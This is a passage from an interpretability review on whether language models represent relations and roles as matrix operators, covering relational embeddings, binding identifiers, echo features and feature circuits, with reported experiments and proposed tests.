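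Pretrained models have a similar problem with facts learned in fine-tuning. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models on pairs of invented facts, such as whom Russ married and where that person was born. The models learned each fact but could not combine the two without writing out the steps. Training the first fact into lower layers and the second into higher ones did not help, so layer order cannot be the only obstacle. The models succeeded when both facts appeared in the same training document or prompt, and often when one was a real fact learned in pretraining.

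In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) shows that the second step works better when the intermediate entity has the hidden state it would have if the text named it. A model fine-tuned on the fact that a person is now a citizen of Japan can state that fact, but it often fails to name the head of state of that person's country. Shi took the hidden state for "Japan" from the sentence "This is about Japan" and inserted it at the end of the phrase "the country of citizenship of [person]". In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on such questions was between 0.21 and 0.28 without the insertion, depending on how Shi had taught the new facts, and about 0.55 with it. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 0.20.

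Shi then added this as a training goal, training the phrase's state in a chosen layer to match the model's state for "Japan". Accuracy reached 0.71, compared with 0.30 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.54 for the model's original facts. This suggests that a relation map from people to countries should produce the state the model has when it processes a country's name, rather than the last-layer state.

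### Which properties have evidence?

| Property | Evidence | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying matrices chains relations | Four family relations, with bilinear matrices | Small transformers without the reversal curse |
| Transposing a matrix reverses a relation | Four family relations, but mostly a consequence of the bilinear form | The same small transformers |
| Inverting an LRE recovers part of the subject | Successful edits and classification | GPT-J and Llama2-7b, among others |
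| Inverting an LRE gives the LRE for the reverse relation | None | – |
| Applying a symmetric relation's LRE twice returns the subject | None | – |
| Multiplying two LREs chains relations | None | – |

The last three properties are assumptions. No one appears to have published a test that multiplies two LREs from a pretrained model and compares the product with the model's answers. Adding function vectors has combined choosing a word with performing an operation on it, but has not combined two relations in sequence. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* obtained its accurate matrices for held-out additions directly from a trained network, not by multiplying the matrices for smaller additions.

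A fair test would first fit a map from a landmark's state to the model's state at the same middle layer when it reads the country's name, then apply the usual LRE for capitals to the result. The landmarks would need to be far from the capital, as Machu Picchu is from Lima, because the Eiffel Tower's state probably already encodes Paris.

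## Do operators supply what a list of features leaves out?

A plain list of features does not include the step from France to its capital, Paris. It also cannot distinguish "The dog chased the cat" from "The cat chased the dog", because both contain the same animals and the same action. An operator that solves one of these problems may not help with the other.

### Stored facts and the current text

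A model learns in training that Paris is the capital of France, and this fact doesn't change from text to text, but who chased whom depends on the text it is reading.

Suppose we tried to estimate an LRE for "chased" that maps the hidden state at "dog" to one that predicts "cat". The state at "dog" is the same in "The dog chased the cat" and "The dog chased the fox", because tokens receive information only from earlier tokens. A fixed map gives one output for each input, so it must be wrong for at least one of the sentences. We could instead read a later state, which might contain the answer, but then the map would not explain how the model combined the dog, the cat and the chasing in that state.

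Some questions involve both gaps. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses a text that places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asks where Bob lives. The model has to connect Bob with Thailand, which it can learn only from the text, and then recall that Thailand's capital is Bangkok, which the text does not mention. An LRE for capitals covers only the second step. The first step is an example of binding, which means tracking which item has which role or property in the current text.

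A transformer has a separate hidden state for each token, so it does not immediately lose the order of the words. The difficulty arises when one state has to represent the whole event, for example at the end of the sentence. Word order alone does not determine the roles, since "The cat was chased by the dog" puts the cat first even though the dog is the chaser.

### Marking a role with a matrix

Wattenberg and Viégas survey several ways in which a network could represent an ordered pair in a single vector. In the simplest, each role has its own matrix:

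r = Ax + By

Here x represents the animal that chases, y represents the animal it chases, and A and B are the same for all animals. Transforming only one of x and y is enough, as in r = x + Ay.

For example, let the vector for "dog" be (1, 0, 0, 0) and the vector for "cat" be (0, 1, 0, 0), and let A swap the first two coordinates with the last two. Then A turns "dog" into (0, 0, 1, 0) and "cat" into (0, 0, 0, 1).

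| Sentence | x + y | x + Ay |
|---|---|---|
| The dog chased the cat | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| The cat chased the dog | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

To find out which animal was chased, we take the dot product of (1, 0, 0, 1) with each animal's transformed vector. The result is 0 for the dog and 1 for the cat, so the cat was chased. The dot products with the original vectors are 1 for the dog and 0 for the cat, so the dog did the chasing.

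In this example the two roles use different coordinates, but they don't have to. If A is a random rotation of a space with thousands of dimensions, the transformed vectors are nearly perpendicular to the original ones, so the same dot products work approximately. The error is larger because the space has to hold twice as many directions.

The form x + Ay resembles an attention head adding a transformed copy of one token's state to another's. In the simplified transformer of *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), one token's state after two heads is the sum of eight embeddings, six of them multiplied by the matrices of the heads that copied them.

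Wattenberg and Viégas warn that the resemblance is not exact. Real transformers also have nonlinear steps, and the matrix of a single head has low rank, so it cannot preserve everything about y. A head's matrix A could also be close to the identity matrix, in which case Ay would be almost the same as y and the order would be lost again.

### Why each concept would appear twice

Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large set. If many states have the form x + Ay, the autoencoder should find four directions for our two animals: (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). In general, it should find 2m directions for m concepts. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features.

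The resulting list would contain two "dog" features and two "cat" features. Someone reading example texts might work out that one "dog" feature is for dogs that chase and the other is for dogs being chased. But the list would not show that the two "dog" features differ in the same way as the two "cat" features.

The matrix A contains this information. Multiplying either animal's first vector by A gives its second, so A sorts the list into pairs and shows what the pairs have in common. For a thousand animals, one vector per animal and the matrix A replace a list of 2,000 unrelated directions. If the autoencoder's training texts included foxes only as chasers, multiplying the "fox" vector by A would also predict the direction for a fox being chased.

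Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for a single linear transformation that pairs up a large number of apparently redundant features. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, some matrix will fit even a thousand random pairs, so a good fit alone would not be enough. A matrix fitted to some of the pairs would also have to find the partners in the rest.

Echo features could also explain why the best direction for detecting a property is sometimes not the best one for changing a model's behaviour. Suppose a layer applies a matrix A to the previous token's state and adds the result to the current token's state, and v is the direction for toxic content. The model represents a toxic current word with v and a toxic previous word with Av. A classifier trained on the last word of each prompt, which is often a harmless word such as "the", might learn to rely on Av. Subtracting Av would remove the record of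 the previous word's toxicity but leave v in place, and v may matter more for what the model writes next. Several studies have reported such mismatches, but Wattenberg and Viégas offer this explanation as speculation and describe their arguments in general as conjectural.

Researchers who work with features have taken up the idea. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah describes attention heads as converting a feature X into related features. One kind of head turns X into prev(X), which represents X at the previous token. Another turns X into say(X), which makes the model more likely to produce X. Olah expects that the new features' directions will often be linear transformations of the original ones, and he cites echo features as the motivation. The update presents this as informal thinking, not a tested result.

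### Keeping two events apart

Role matrices preserve who chases and who flees, but they can lose track of which chaser goes with which animal. If we add up the vectors for "The dog chased the cat" and "The fox chased the hen", the total is

dog + fox + A cat + A hen

Suppose a network multiplies each animal's vector by a matrix for its role, chaser or chased, and adds the results. "The dog chased the hen" and "The fox chased the cat" then give the same total as "The dog chased the cat" and "The fox chased the hen." The network could avoid this by multiplying the vector for each event by a different matrix before adding them. Wattenberg and Viégas show that repeating this step can represent a whole tree, such as the structure of a sentence within a sentence.

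Tensor products are another solution. Instead of adding the two vectors, the network multiplies every coordinate of one by every coordinate of the other, which gives a matrix, xyᵀ. If the animals' vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, then

(dog catᵀ + fox henᵀ) hen = fox

so asking who chased the hen gives the right answer even when both events are in the same sum. The problem is size, because the product of two hidden states has as many entries as an LRE's full matrix, far too many to fit in a hidden state.

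Compressing the product back to the original size introduces noise. In *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures*, Hiratani and Sompolinsky (2022) calculated the size of this noise for random vectors. With a standard compression method, the mean squared error in recovering one item was 0.5 even when the vector held a single pair, while always guessing zero would give an error of 1. The best method they found reduced the error to 0.2.

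Feature-finding methods would also have more trouble with tensor products than with role matrices. m concepts form m² possible pairs, each with its own direction, and many pairs are too rare for an autoencoder to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas found mixed evidence that networks use such products. A study of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, was largely negative, while recurrent networks showed some signs of tensor structure.

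### Binding identifiers

A network can also mark two items as belonging together by giving them matching labels, as a database does with shared ID numbers. This is the mechanism with the most direct evidence in pretrained models. Feng and Steinhardt propose that in the example about Alice and Bob, the model adds one label to the states for Alice and France and another to the states for Bob and Thailand:

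state of the k-th person = vector for the person + b(k)

state of the k-th country = vector for the country + c(k)

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose label matches Bob's.

To test this in LLaMA-30B, they estimated the difference between the two country labels by averaging over 500 samples, so that the particular countries cancelled out. They then added this difference to the state for France and subtracted it from the state for Thailand, which should swap their labels. The model now connected Alice with Bangkok and Bob with Paris. Its accuracy, judged by the original text, fell from at least 99% to 3% or less. Swapping the people's labels had the same effect, and swapping both sets at once brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Using random vectors of the same length instead made almost no difference.

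Labels estimated from a task about coloured shapes also work for people and countries, though less well. In a version with three people, where guessing would be right a third of the time, they gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for labels estimated from the same task. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in all the sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA models they tested, although they found a different mechanism in one question-answering task.

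Like a feature, a binding identifier is a vector that the model adds to a state, but it does not represent a property. All that matters is whether two identifiers match, so a method for finding features may find nothing interpretable. An attention head could do the matching, as Feng and Steinhardt suggest, because its score is a product of two tokens' states. Lee (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, has since identified small subspaces for binding within those products.

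*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) later found that the labels largely encode the order in which the text mentions things. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that order becomes unreliable in long lists. The researchers tested nine models on texts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" A model could find Ann by her position in the second clause, by locating the clause that contains "pie", or by following a direct pointer to "Ann" formed earlier. The researchers replaced the last token's state with one from another text, chosen so that each method would give a different answer. With 20 clauses, position explained only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers about the middle of the list. A combination of all three methods predicted the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

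Bindings also have to change when something described in a text moves. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, traced such updates to a small group of attention heads in Gemma and Llama models, though the two families encode the binding differently.

When a text gives several facts about each person, the model must also track the relation. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts in which, for example, Jose was born in Austin and now lives in Berlin. In Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the state at "Berlin" encodes two numbers, one for the person's order of mention and one for the relation's order of mention. Plotted in two dimensions, the states form a rough grid, with a cell for each combination of person and relation.

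Dai and colleagues could change which relation the model used by adding a vector that moved a state from one cell of the grid towards the next. This lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the answer in the new cell. Disturbing the states along the grid's directions reduced accuracy sharply, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect. So in this setting a relation behaves like a coordinate, and the model does not seem to need a separate matrix for "lives in". This is evidence against assuming that relations are always operators.

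### Three meanings of "operator"

The word "operator" can refer to an LRE, to a role matrix, or to the mapping that a function vector selects:

| Operator | Input | Output | Evidence in pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRE | A subject's hidden state | A state that predicts the object | Predicts and changes answers well for some relations, poorly for others |
| Role matrix | The vector for an item | A vector for the same item in a particular role | Indirect: hidden states contain information about roles |
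| Mapping selected by a function vector | A word in the prompt | The model's answer | The vectors work in many models, but they do not reveal the form of the mapping |

An LRE and the mapping associated with a function vector both take one item to a different one, such as France to Paris. A role matrix keeps the same item and changes only the model's information about it. Evidence for LREs is therefore not evidence for role matrices, even though both are matrices that act on hidden states.

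The closest thing to a demonstration of role matrices comes from networks trained on an artificial task. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers to continue patterns of arbitrary tokens. Given the example "cup pen pen" and the start "hat key", the right answer is "key"; given "cup pen cup" and the same start, it is "hat". The networks stored the two new tokens in separate subspaces, one for each role. Later layers then appeared to rotate these subspaces according to the pattern, so that the right token could determine the output.

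Li and Webb also switched the pattern by changing the state at the example's third token, subtracting the average vector for one role and adding the average vector for the other. In networks trained on at least 100,000 examples, this made the model give the other pattern's answer essentially every time. The added vector therefore selected the mapping, much as a function vector does. The evidence for the rotation itself is less direct, because it comes from plots of the states and from linear classifiers. Li and Webb note that pretrained models solve a similar task differently, using attention heads that retrieve the token.

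### Do pretrained models encode roles?

*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared hidden states for sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author", its passive form, and a version with the two people swapped. In four models, including BERT and Llama 2 7B, the similarity of two sentences' states reflected their grammatical form, not whether the same person did the saving. People's similarity judgments did depend on who did what to whom. Some attention heads distinguished these roles regardless of the grammar, so the models had extracted the information, but it had little influence on the overall state.

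In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) found much clearer traces of roles by training linear classifiers on sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse. The classifiers identified who did what from the hidden state at the end of the sentence, with about 98% accuracy in Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models.

They then reduced each state to its 16 most active directions in the Jacobian lens, which are labeled with words. Accuracy fell to between 57% and 59%, compared with 50% for guessing and 59% to 64% for a random subspace of the same size. A list of concepts was predicted to fail in this way. But the rest of the state still gave 95% to 98% accuracy, so the result is evidence only against this particular list, and features without word labels might still represent roles.

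A general "person who acts" feature does not seem to explain the classifiers' success. When Dawlah and colleagues trained a classifier on two pairs of nouns and tested it on a third, accuracy was only 28% at the end of the sentence and 59% to 64% at the noun's own token.

Role matrices might help to explain this. If a sentence's state has the form x + Ay, then exchanging the doctor and the nurse changes it by

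(doctor + A nurse) − (nurse + A doctor) = (I − A)(doctor − nurse)

where I is the identity matrix. The direction that distinguishes the two sentences depends on the nouns, so a classifier trained on doctors and nurses would not necessarily work for drivers and passengers. A tensor product would have the same consequence, however. And neither explains why accuracy was well below 50%, which the researchers attribute to the way they set up the test.

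Researchers could run a stronger experiment based on the equation by estimating I − A from many pairs of nouns and using it to predict the direction for a new pair. Accurate predictions would be evidence for a role matrix, while a classifier's accuracy on familiar pairs shows only that the information is present.

### The reply from feature-based work

A feature-based account includes more than a list of features. Researchers also study the weights through which features in one layer affect those in the next, and these connections may already express relations.

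The best-known example is from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". To trace how it does this, the researchers replaced the model's MLPs with a network of 30 million features, most of them inactive at any one time, and calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and "capital" features activated "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together led to "say Austin".

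The researchers checked this circuit by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing the "say a capital" features made it give answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

On this account, "capital" and "Texas" are both features, and the weights combine them to get from Texas to Austin without a separate object for the relation. The account also handles two steps in a row, which LREs can do only with a way to turn one map's output into the next map's input.

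The researchers say that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two-step route. They kept the attention patterns fixed as they were in the original model, so the circuit does not explain why the model moved information from one token to another. For "The dog chased the cat", that missing explanation may matter most. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the method to explain attention patterns through pairs of features.

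### Are the connections themselves the operators?

The reply is that the connections between features carry out the relation, so they need a description of their own. One circuit connects "Texas" to "say Austin", and another connects "California" to "say Sacramento". A list of such connections doesn't show that they are cases of one relation, just as a list of echo features doesn't show that its two "dog" entries belong together. The California experiment suggests that the connections do have something in common, because the rest of the circuit still worked when California replaced Texas. Replacing Texas with something that was not a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention, so the shared part may not work equally well for every kind of place.

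Some of the same researchers have made a version of this argument. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, observe that their earlier method breaks addition into a lookup table. One feature, for example, handles only sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. They consider this accurate in a sense but inefficient, because it misses the geometric structure that lets a simple transformation do the adding. Their alternative represents an MLP's output as

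sum over transforms t of gₜ(x) UₜVₜx

Here x is the hidden state, UₜVₜ is a low-rank matrix, and gₜ(x) is a gate that is zero for most inputs. Each transform is a linear map that the model applies only in certain contexts. Features still represent what is in the state. Transforms describe how features in one layer become features in the next, so researchers can use transforms to label the connections in a circuit.

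In Claude 3.5 Haiku, even the smallest of these mixtures reproduced a middle layer better than feature-based replacements trained with 1,024 times as much computation. In another model, the mixtures' Jacobians were also closer to the original layer's.

These results support describing the computation with matrices, but they do not show that each matrix corresponds to a relation. The work is preliminary, and the researchers had difficulty interpreting individual transforms. In one case, a "France" feature activated a "Paris" feature through a "France" transform, which seems to repeat the subject. If transforms corresponded to relations, we would expect a "capital" transform that also works for Japan.

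An operator is also not necessarily simpler than a list of connections between features. Once we know the features, 50 connections are enough to list the capitals of the 50 states, while a full matrix for hidden states of 4,096 coordinates has almost 17 million entries. Even at rank 200, the matrix takes about 1.6 million numbers. It is worthwhile only if it predicts connections outside the data used to estimate it, or if it applies to far more cases than a list could cover. Role matrices are more likely to meet the second condition, because almost any noun can be the one that chases or the one that flees.

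### What each side would have to show

Those who think that features and weights are enough would have to find a circuit for "The dog chased the cat" that includes the attention patterns. Changing the circuit's features should reverse the model's answer to "Who did the chasing?" in both active and passive sentences, and the circuit should also work for nouns that weren't used to find it. If the circuit needed separate features for a dog that chases and a dog that flees, they would also have to explain how the two features are related without introducing a matrix.

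Those who favour operators would have to find a role matrix in a pretrained model, estimate it from some nouns, and use it to swap the roles of other nouns without changing the model's other outputs about them. The matrix would also have to do better than both binding identifiers and a fixed vector for each role, since either may be enough as long as the two animals have separate tokens.

The two sides could test their accounts of stored facts on the same circuits. Researchers could measure the connections from US states to their capitals, estimate one low-rank map from 40 of the states, and predict the connections for the other ten. If the predictions were accurate, the map would describe something the separate connections do not show. If the predictions were no better than chance, the list of 50 connections would be the better account.
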